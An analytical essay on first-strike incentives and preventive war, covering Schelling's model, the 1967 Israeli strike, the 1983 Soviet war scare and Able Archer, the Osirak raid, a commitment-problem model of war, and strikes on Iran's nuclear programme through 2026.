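Thomas Schelling had analysed this kind of crisis in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same reason to be afraid.

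The payoffs below give the threshold for a first strike. They are illustrative and are the same for both sides.

| What happens | Exposed aircraft | Dispersed and sheltered aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side strikes | 0 | 0 |
| The state strikes a rival that waits | −20 | −20 |
| Both strike | −60 | −60 |
| The rival strikes while the state waits | −100 | −65 |
| Striking pays if the chance of attack is above | 1/3 | 4/5 |

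Let q be the probability that the rival will attack. Striking has an expected payoff of −60q − 20(1 − q), and waiting has −100q. Striking is therefore better when

40q > 20(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

A state loses 40 by waiting when its rival attacks, since it gets −100 instead of −60, and loses 20 by attacking a rival that would not have attacked. A state with these payoffs may therefore strike even if it thinks peace is more likely than war.

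If the state disperses and shelters its aircraft, the loss from wrongly waiting is only 5, and the threshold rises to 20 / (20 + 5), or 4/5. The state becomes much less dangerous to its rival without giving up any weapons. Schelling concluded that a government may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to achieve surprise. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

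Schelling also found that, contrary to a common intuition, such fears do not feed on each other until a small risk becomes a large one. This assumes that both sides calculate and that both know how likely the other is to attack even without being afraid, whether through malice, irrationality or accident. With exposed aircraft, suppose that this basic chance is one in five for each side. That is below the threshold of 1/3, so neither strikes out of fear, each can work out that the other will not, and the risk does not grow. But if the basic chance for one side is two in five, its rival will strike to forestall it. The first side can foresee this, so it strikes too, and war becomes certain.

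The risk can rise gradually if people act on nerves instead of calculation. Each man's fear makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the other further. Schelling noted that a pair of equations could describe this process, much as Richardson's equations describe arms races. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, show that calculating governments can also fall into this spiral if neither knows how reluctant the other is to fight. They call this the Hobbesian trap.

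To see how the trap works, suppose each government thinks the other is equally likely to be any of five types. One type always attacks. The others attack only if they put the chance of being attacked above 15, 35, 55 and 75 per cent respectively. The type that always attacks creates a 20 per cent chance of attack, which is enough to make the 15 per cent type attack too. That raises the chance to 40 per cent, which makes the 35 per cent type attack, and so on until all five attack. If the type that always attacks had a probability of only 10 per cent, none of the others would attack.

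### Exposed airfields and an army of reservists

The first-strike advantage in 1967 was large, and both sides could see it. The CIA's *Military Capabilities of Israel and the Arab States* (1967), written on 26 May, estimated that Israel could win control of the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first. If Egypt struck first, Israel would need two or three days and might lose up to half of its air force. Aircraft parked in the open were easy targets, and the distances were so short that an attacker could arrive within minutes. Egypt was also moving aircraft to forward airfields in Sinai, which made them more threatening to Israel but easier for Israel to hit.

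Israeli ministers understood this early. On 21 May Yisrael Galili, one of the cabinet's hawks, asked how Israel's air force could be sure of knocking out Egypt's before Egypt attacked. Yaacov Lozowick describes the exchange in Tablet, drawing on cabinet transcripts that Israel kept secret for fifty years.

Waiting also strained Israel's economy in a way that it did not strain Egypt's, because most Israeli soldiers were reservists with civilian jobs. Meir Amit, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, went to Washington at the start of June and described the problem to CIA officials. Their record of his remarks, *Views of General Meir Amit, Head of the Israel Intelligence Service* (1967), was declassified in March 2026. Amit said that the harvest was still in the fields because there was nobody to bring it in, and that Israel could not send its reservists home while 82,000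 Egyptian troops stayed in Sinai. In his view, Nasser could have ruined Israel's economy just by moving his army there, without any act of aggression.

This makes a peace with the reserves still mobilised worth less than 0. If it is worth −10, a state that attacks wrongly loses only 10, and the threshold falls from 1/3 to 10 / (10 + 40), or 1/5. If it is worth less than −20, striking is the better choice even if the rival does not intend to attack. A state in that position may start a war without fearing a surprise attack, although it will still want the advantage of striking first.

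Israel's generals pressed this argument on the cabinet on 2 June. The air force commander said that every day of delay could make the war worse for Israel, and the quartermaster, Matti Peled, kept asking what the government was waiting for. Mitch Ginsburg's *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War* quotes the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, as speaking of "a military and diplomatic noose". Eshkol replied that the army owed its equipment to foreign help, and that he needed a few more days to avoid losing that help.

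American officials thought that delay did Israel much less harm. In *Who Would Win a War?*, a White House memorandum of 3 June, Robert Ginsburgh (1967) estimated that the week since 28 May had added about a day to an Israeli advance to the Suez Canal and 5 to 10 per cent to Israeli casualties. He expected another week to do further damage, but at a slower rate. Amit believed that the Egyptians' entrenchment in Sinai had probably doubled the casualties Israel would suffer, and Israel's leaders acted on his estimate.

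### Was the strike preemptive?

The political scientist Dan Reiter counts 1967 among the very few preemptive wars. An American official who reviewed the evidence for the White House called Israel's attack a "pre-emptive strike, pure and simple", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. But a strike is preemptive only if the attacker believes that an attack by the other side is imminent, and the evidence that Israel's leaders believed this is mixed.

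Israeli leaders feared an air attack. Rabin told ministers on 26 May that there was evidence that Egypt intended to attack, and on 4 June the head of military intelligence reported that some Egyptian commando units seemed to be preparing for an attack. Amit thought a surprise air strike on Israel's airfields or its nuclear site at Dimona "very possible" if Israel continued to do nothing. The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967) also described the Israelis as increasingly nervous about an Egyptian first strike from the air.

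But Amit said in the same conversation that Nasser would not attack on the ground for the moment, and would prefer to provoke Israel into starting the war. Nasser had personally assured U Thant that Egypt would not attack first, according to the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967). Such a promise is easy to make, but CIA analysts independently judged it "highly unlikely" that he wanted a military showdown. An article in New Politics that is critical of Israel points out that Amit, as head of Mossad, told the US defence secretary on 1 June that the two countries agreed on the military intelligence and its interpretation.

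Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before the war and later became prime minister, supported part of the critics' case in a speech in August 1982. He said Egypt's troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and added, "We must be honest with ourselves. We decided to attack him." *Excerpts from Begin Speech* also shows him calling the war one of self-defence in the noblest sense. Begin was speaking during Israel's invasion of Lebanon and had reason to argue that Israel had also chosen earlier wars. His words are therefore weaker evidence of what the cabinet believed in 1967 than its own transcripts.

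Critics also cite American estimates that Israel would win whoever struck first. President Johnson told Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, "you will whip hell out of them". These estimates show that Israel was unlikely to be destroyed, but not that it had no reason to fear being struck first. Amit himself expected Israel to win in three to four weeks, with about 4,000 military dead or wounded. A state that is confident of victory can still badly want to avoid losing half its air force on the first morning.

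Israeli officials' claims to Washington need some discounting, because the officials wanted arms and political support. On 25 May they passed on a Mossad estimate that the Arab armies badly outgunned Israel. *Getting it Right* (Robarge, 2005) recounts that CIA analysts concluded within hours that the estimate was not serious and was probably a ploy to get American help. A government that strikes first also has reason to describe its attack as a response. On the morning of the war, Israel told American officials that Egyptian tanks had advanced at dawn and that Egyptian jets were approaching, but the CIA soon established that Israel had fired first.

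The blockade is another explanation for the strike. Israel had withdrawn from Sinai in 1957 in return for international assurances of free passage through the straits, and CIA analysts expected it to feel compelled to fight unless other powers reopened them. The analysts agreed with the Israelis that accepting the closure would encourage more dangerous Arab pressure later. But Amit called the straits a pretext, and Eban told the cabinet on 4 June that American efforts to break the blockade would take at least another week and would do nothing about the Arab armies. The closure seems to have mattered mostly as evidence of what Nasser would do if unopposed.

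By 4 June every minister thought war was inevitable, and most thought waiting would make it worse. That reasoning is closer to prevention than to preemption, though the ministers were thinking in days and weeks instead of years. Fear of an Egyptian air strike made delay seem even more dangerous, and the exposed airfields determined how Israel attacked.

The belief that war was inevitable also made further diplomacy look like delay. Nasser was willing to send his vice president to Washington, and the State Department's *Prewar Crisis, May 15–June 4, 1967* records that Johnson's advisers wanted to receive him, even though one of them found Nasser's position "quite uncompromising". Israel attacked before the vice president could go. The visit might have ended the crisis, or it might have left the Egyptian army in Sinai and Israel's reservists away from their jobs for several more weeks.

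Israel's aims grew once the danger had passed. On the second day of the war Eshkol wondered aloud about taking southern Lebanon to solve Israel's water problems, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, talked of holding Sharm el-Sheikh, at the mouth of the straits, for 300 years. The army moved into the West Bank and the Golan Heights faster than the cabinet could debate the moves. Israel's neighbours could reasonably take this as proof that it had wanted their land all along, although the ministers had gone to war expecting thousands of deaths and had made no plans for the territory.

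The war also drew in the nuclear powers. On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced through the Golan, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened over the hotline to Washington to take military action unless Israel stopped. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, knowing that Soviet submarines would report its change of course. A ceasefire took hold later that day.

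## The Soviet watch for a surprise nuclear attack, 1981–1983

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. He made the search for signs of such an attack the agency's top priority. The search became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", and Soviet military intelligence joined it. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of its nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

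*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, makes the fullest case that the danger was real. The Board, which advises the White House on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles uses the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that the danger was not real.

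### Why Soviet leaders feared a first strike

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, but many were easy targets. The Advisory Board reports that crews could launch about 95 per cent of the missiles in silos within minutes. But the bombers needed hours or days of preparation, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally at sea. The Board estimated that the forces surviving a surprise attack could have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads Soviet war plans required. Soviet military writers also believed that whoever launched massed nuclear strikes first would have an overwhelming advantage. In exercises, Soviet forces usually fired just before NATO did.

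By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised the Soviet Union's warning time for missiles launched from the United States to about 30 minutes. But NATO planned to station a new American missile, the Pershing II, in West Germany at the end of that year, and Soviet planners calculated that it would give Moscow only about eight minutes' warning. The missile's range was about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases, but the planners believed it was 2,500.

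American forces were also testing Soviet defences. In April 1983 a fleet of 40 ships, including three aircraft carriers, sailed close to the Kamchatka Peninsula, and a plane from one of the carriers flew over a Soviet naval base. The Raven's blog essay *In 1983 we came closer to nuclear war than we knew* describes the episode.

A month earlier Reagan had announced a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. According to Miles, Warsaw Pact leaders imagined that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and the defences would stop the rest. Jervis had counted missile defences for cities as offensive weapons for this reason. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, wrote in *Pravda* that a layman might find the plan attractive because it seemed defensive, but that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

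### What the agents had to report

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station and others in NATO countries a standing order to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. Headquarters assumed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. Agents who noticed the preparations in that time could warn Moscow before the attack began, which radar could not do.

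The signs were often remote from any missile. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue from a year after Able Archer, sorts them into areas such as politics, intelligence work and civil defence. Miles lists many of them:

- full car parks at government buildings and changes in when secretaries arrived for work
- officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls
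- blood drives, and the dispersal of blood banks
- museums closing to move their collections
- the mass slaughter of livestock
- large transfers of money to banks in neutral countries

KGB stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said the stations also had to pass on alarming information they did not believe. The London officers who worked on RYAN kept sending reports, although according to the Advisory Board none of them thought an attack was close and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

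The Board describes a cycle in which worried Soviet leaders demanded more reports, and the reports made them more worried. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised the station that month and singled out a report on a local campaign for blood donors. American intelligence unwittingly contributed to Soviet fears. The FBI noted that some double agents under US control had passed on material that Moscow could interpret as evidence of plans for a preemptive attack.

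The KGB also had a computer model that compared the two countries' overall power, using about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. It fixed American power at 100. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Board could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo, the committee of top Soviet leaders.

### How much an alarm should change a watcher's mind

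RYAN's designers faced a statistical problem that better agents could not have solved. Suppose that in any given month there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an enemy is preparing to attack. The indicators appear in 90 per cent of months with real preparations, and in 2 per cent of ordinary months. Out of a million months, 100 would contain real preparations, and 90 of those would set off an alarm. The other 999,900 months would produce 19,998 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

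90 / (90 + 19,998) ≈ 0.45%.

A more suspicious watcher, who starts from a chance of 1 in 100, expects 9,000 true alarms in a million months and 19,800 false ones. For that watcher the same alarm means

9,000 / (9,000 + 19,800) ≈ 31%.

Both have done the arithmetic correctly. The indicators are 45 times as common before an attack as in ordinary months, so the alarm multiplies their estimated odds of an attack by 45. They disagree because they began with different views of the enemy.

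The false-alarm rate matters just as much, and RYAN's reporting rules could only raise it. The table shows the effect of agents passing on every rumour, if this raises the share of ordinary months with an alarm from 2 to 20 per cent.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After an alarm, if 2% of ordinary months produce one | After an alarm, if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% | 0.045% |
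| 1 in 100 | 31% | 4.3% |

A headquarters that rewards alarming reports but still assumes that false alarms are rare will estimate the chance of an attack at 31 per cent when it should be about 4 per cent.

The longer a list of warning indicators is, the more likely it is that at least one will appear by chance. The KGB and its allies eventually settled on 292. If each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 95 per cent of fortnights.

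Repeated alarms are persuasive only if they are independent. A second independent alarm would raise the first watcher's estimate from 0.45 to 17 per cent, and the suspicious watcher's from 31 to 95 per cent. A second report of the same newspaper story should change neither estimate. But KGB officers customarily sent their reports without naming specific sources, so Moscow would have had trouble telling independent alarms from repeated ones.

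### The airliner and the satellite alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, later told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's Stasi, that the Soviets had been certain the airliner was on a spying mission.

On 26 September a Soviet early-warning satellite system indicated a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says he broke the rules by not telling his superiors. Miles writes that the General Staff in Moscow learned of his judgement and accepted it immediately. He argues that commanders who expected an American attack would have challenged Petrov. That is a reasonable inference, but the system was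 only a year old, and the commanders may have accepted his judgement because they distrusted the equipment.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a larger series of NATO exercises. The United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe for the series, in 170 flights under radio silence, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). Able Archer itself was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters practised making decisions and sending orders. In the script, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear weapons.

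NATO held the exercise every year but added new features in 1983. Headquarters staff tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and sent messages moving imaginary forces through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. The White House kept Reagan and other senior officials out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

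Soviet planners had reason to worry about exercises. Their war games assumed that NATO would turn a large training exercise into an attack, and the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover when it sent troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. An exercise also makes the military signs of an attack nearly useless as a warning, since they appear whether or not an attack is coming.

The Soviet alert began on the evening of 2 November, before the main part of the exercise. Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. The Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland also went on alert, and American intelligence later said its measures included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". These details come from a 1989 letter by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots,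 reproduced in an *Editorial Note* in the US government's official history of its foreign relations.

The Advisory Board also reports that Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Soviet air units suspended all flights from 4 to 10 November except for more than 36 intelligence missions. But the alert did not extend to the whole Soviet arsenal. According to Miles, some intercontinental missile bases raised their readiness but never came near the level required for war.

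Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned of the East German alert on 5 November 1983. When his commander asked whether American forces should raise their readiness, Perroots advised him to wait. He did not yet know about the alert in Poland, and he later wrote that he was unsure what he would have said if he had known. He added that KGB analysts had predicted that the West would attack from an alert stage called State Orange, which NATO forces were simulating at that moment. A real American alert could have seemed to confirm the prediction.

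### How close was it?

The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It mainly criticized American analysts, who had declared in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the analysts should have set out several explanations for Soviet behavior, such as propaganda, infighting in the Kremlin and real fear, and estimated how likely each was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Real fear might have seemed the least likely explanation in 1984, but wrongly dismissing it would have done the most harm, because American commanders might then have kept frightening a nuclear power without knowing it.

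Miles thinks the Board took Western beliefs about Soviet fears as evidence of those fears. A month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN had yet to be made. Miles concludes that RYAN was still a research project and that nobody would have trusted it as grounds for war. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

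The East German military knew the script of the exercise in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but when it met on 15 November it discussed only domestic matters. Miles also reports that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared an attack under cover of the exercise would have been unlikely to end the alert then.

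There is strong evidence that the Politburo did not consider a preemptive strike. No document shows it doing so, and several former officials have said that news of the Able Archer 83 exercise never reached the Soviet leadership. Those officials had reputations to protect, and the KGB's archives are still mostly closed, but the East German and Czechoslovak files support the same conclusion.

Miles's case about RYAN is weaker. Even if the computer side of the project was unfinished, KGB stations could already have been collecting reports by hand, as the London station was. Miles also suggests that the air alert was partly meant to remind Washington of Soviet readiness, but Soviet commanders ordered many of the measures in secret, and American intelligence took about a week to notice that the planes had stopped flying. The alert therefore looks more like a precaution by an air force that thought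 an attack unlikely but possible.

A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. His national security adviser later said that Reagan had suspected the fear might be an act, and that reports of it did not change his policy.

### When watching calms and when it alarms

Good spying probably helped keep the Soviet reaction limited. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet listeners also monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's circuits for releasing nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. These sources could reassure Moscow in a way that most of RYAN's indicators could not, because the absence of a possible warning sign, such as a blood drive, did little to rule out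 an attack.

Arms treaties depended on surveillance too. In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and missile defences, and each relied on its own satellites to count the other's weapons. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The 1987 treaty that abolished the Pershing II and its Soviet counterparts also let inspectors visit missile bases and watch factory gates. Inspections built trust and also limited the harm if that trust was misplaced, because a cheat would have less time to build up a lead. Both governments had agreed in advance on what to count, and a low count was as useful to the inspectors as a high one.

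Accurate information can also be frightening. Naval secrets sold by John Walker's American spy ring showed the Soviets how well the US Navy could track their submarines. A country that can track a submarine or a mobile missile closely enough to count it may also be able to destroy it. It may use some of the same satellites and sensors to verify a treaty as to plan a first strike.

### From a false alarm to a nuclear war

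A mistaken warning could have led to war in two main ways. In the first, Soviet leaders would have received a false report of incoming missiles and fired their own before the warheads were due to land. The Advisory Board estimated that they would usually have had ten minutes at most to confer and give the order. If time was very short, the general secretary could authorise a launch alone. In November 1983 the general secretary was Andropov, who was seriously ill.

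The second way is slower. One side raises its readiness because of an exercise, the other detects this through sensors and intelligence reports and does the same, and each treats the other's precautions as evidence of an attack. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Perroots's advice prevented one possible step in that process.

Forces that can survive an attack reduce both dangers. In September 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote that the defending side would always have enough weapons left to inflict unacceptable damage, and that only "suicides" would strike first. The Board's figures support him, since a quarter of 6,100 warheads is still about 1,500. A government that is sure it can retaliate can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. In the earlier example, the suspicious watcher's 31 per cent is just below the one-in-three threshold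 for striking first with exposed aircraft, and far below the four-in-five threshold with sheltered ones.

Surviving warheads are useless, however, if nobody is left to order their launch. Soviet planners feared the Pershing II largely because they thought it could destroy command posts around Moscow with almost no warning. They responded partly by preparing to fire faster. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had four hours to launch after receiving an order, and by the mid-1980s they could launch in 20 minutes. This left an enemy less time to destroy them before they fired, but also left the Soviets less time to discover a mistake.

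## Attacks on nuclear programmes: Iraq in 1981 and Iran since 2025

A government that expects a rival to become much more dangerous can try to prevent this by force. Nuclear programmes attract preventive attacks because a state is far easier to attack shortly before it has a bomb than shortly after. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025. The bombing did heavy damage in both countries, but it is much less clear that it made a nuclear-armed rival less likely in the long run.

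### The raid on Osirak

France supplied the Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, for civilian research. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were supposed to make sure Iraq did not use it for weapons. Israel's leaders did not trust this arrangement. A running reactor produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, and Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister in 1981, said after the raid that Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs", leading to another Holocaust.

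In 1977 Israel approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941. Iran was not interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Iranian jets bombed the reactor days later but did only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back.

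### What Iraq did next

Iraq lost the reactor but kept its scientists. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Without a reactor to make plutonium, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. This means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs use, from less than 1 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent.

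According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, the research centre where Osirak had stood. By 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning nuclear material into weapons. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer judges that a decade after the raid Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and if Iraq had tried, its foreign suppliers would probably have cut off the fuel. This weakens the argument that the raid bought time. People who make that argument point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but they assume that Osirak would have produced one sooner.

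The two camps may also be judging the raid over different periods. Suppose, for illustration, that without the raid Iraq had a 30 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb and would have needed six years, and that the raid raised that chance to 90 per cent but extended the time needed to eleven years. The raid would then look like a success after eight years, when it had cut the chance that Iraq had a bomb from 30 per cent to zero, but a failure after twelve, when it had raised that chance from 30 to 90 per cent.

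After Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition went to war with Iraq and bombed its nuclear sites in 1991. Some sites escaped, partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. The Modern War Institute suggests that without that war, Iraq's secret programme might have produced the nuclear weapon that Israel's 1981 attack was meant to prevent. It cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who uses the term "preventive war paradox" for attacks that succeed as military operations but leave the attacker less secure in the long term.

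Braut-Hegghammer has strong evidence of what Iraq did after the raid, but necessarily weaker evidence of what it would have done without the raid, since Saddam was fighting a long war with Iran and might have wanted a bomb anyway. The raid probably delayed any bomb made with Osirak's plutonium, but that was never Iraq's most promising route to a bomb.

### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments do not agree on roughly what a war would have given each of them and avoid the destruction. Suppose the stake is worth 1, one state would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. That state can expect 0.6 from war, and its rival 0.2. Both would do better with any deal that gives the first state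 between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of Fearon's answers was that each side has secrets about its strength and reasons to lie about them. Another was the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise to show restraint later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

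A simple model shows how large a shift has to be. The declining state would win a war with probability p now and p − d later. War costs it c per period and settles the stakes for good. The weight on the next period is δ, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Fighting now is therefore worth

(p − c) / (1 − δ).

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole stake, worth 1. After the shift the rising state makes the offers, and it needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

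1 + δ(p − d − c) / (1 − δ).

The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than this, which simplifies to

δd > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c).

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Dividing by 0.9 gives a threshold of just over 4.4 percentage points, so a 4.5-point fall in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war. Fighting is then worth 6, and waiting at most 5.995.

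This figure is so small because of the model's assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | A sudden shift causes war if it is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.4 points |
| War costs three times as much (c = 0.3) | 6.7 points |
| War settles the stakes for only five periods, and then the shift happens anyway | 12.9 points |
| After the shift, the two sides share the savings from avoiding war equally | 14.4 points |
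| The next period counts for half as much as this one (δ = 0.5) | 40 points |

How much the states value the future matters most. With δ = 0.9, everything after the first period is worth nine times as much as the first period itself, so even a small permanent loss outweighs anything the rising state can offer at once. Making war more damaging changes little, because the declining state would suffer the same damage in a later war, and the rising state would use the declining state's reluctance to fight to drive a harder bargain.

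The model also assumes that the shift is certain and comes in one jump. If the declining state lost 20 points in five equal steps, there would be no war, because the rising state could compensate it for each 4-point step, although it would have to hand over 96 per cent of the stake in the first period. If a 20-point shift had only a one-in-five chance of happening, its expected size would be 4 points, and the declining state would wait. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis of such strikes, includes this uncertainty among the reasons for caution, because a hostile regime may fall or outside powers may stop its programme, as happened in Libya.

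Acquiring a first nuclear weapon is close to the sudden jump in power in the model, and some writers on AI expect preventive attacks on AI projects because they expect a similar jump. But a strike that only delays the bomb fits the third row of the table, where the shift in power has to be about three times as large to justify a war.

### Iran before the strikes

A rival would have less reason to attack a rising state that could prove it was limiting its own rise. In 2015 Iran agreed with world powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. According to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon the limits a year later. Iran could not be sure that the next American president would honour a bargain, so the commitment problem affected both sides.

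Sabotage followed in July 2020, when an explosion badly damaged a plant at Natanz that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A second attack, probably by Israel, hit the site on 11 April 2021. Five days later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level ever and technically close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. The timing suggests retaliation, but Iran had also just started indirect talks with the United States and may have wanted something to bargain with.

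In 2022 an adviser to Iran's supreme leader said the country could make a bomb but had not decided whether to. Iran's position was dangerous in the same way as Germany's when Tirpitz's fleet was half-built, because it was capable enough to alarm its enemies but had no weapon to deter them.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations to the inspectors. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined on 22 June by attacking three nuclear sites, and the fighting ended two days later.

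The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. It also estimates how much uranium Iran had when the bombing started.

| Enrichment level | Uranium, kg |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
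| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

The first four rows list uranium in a compound that centrifuges can process. The 440.9 kg at up to 60 per cent would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Most of the enrichment work is already done by that stage, so a state could finish enriching the uranium with far fewer centrifuges than if it started with natural uranium. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of this stock survived.

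The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. In November the agency's board passed a resolution calling for an account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said the damage to the country's plants had stopped enrichment, but inspectors could not verify this.

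### The war of 2026

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

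The attackers called this a "pre-emptive" strike, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026), while Israel described its strikes as "preventive", according to Republic World's *How the 108-Days of US-Israel-Iran War Unfolded*. "Preventive" fits better because the war's stated aim, as reported in The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, was to stop Iran from building an atomic bomb. That aim reflects fear of Iran's future power rather than of an imminent attack.

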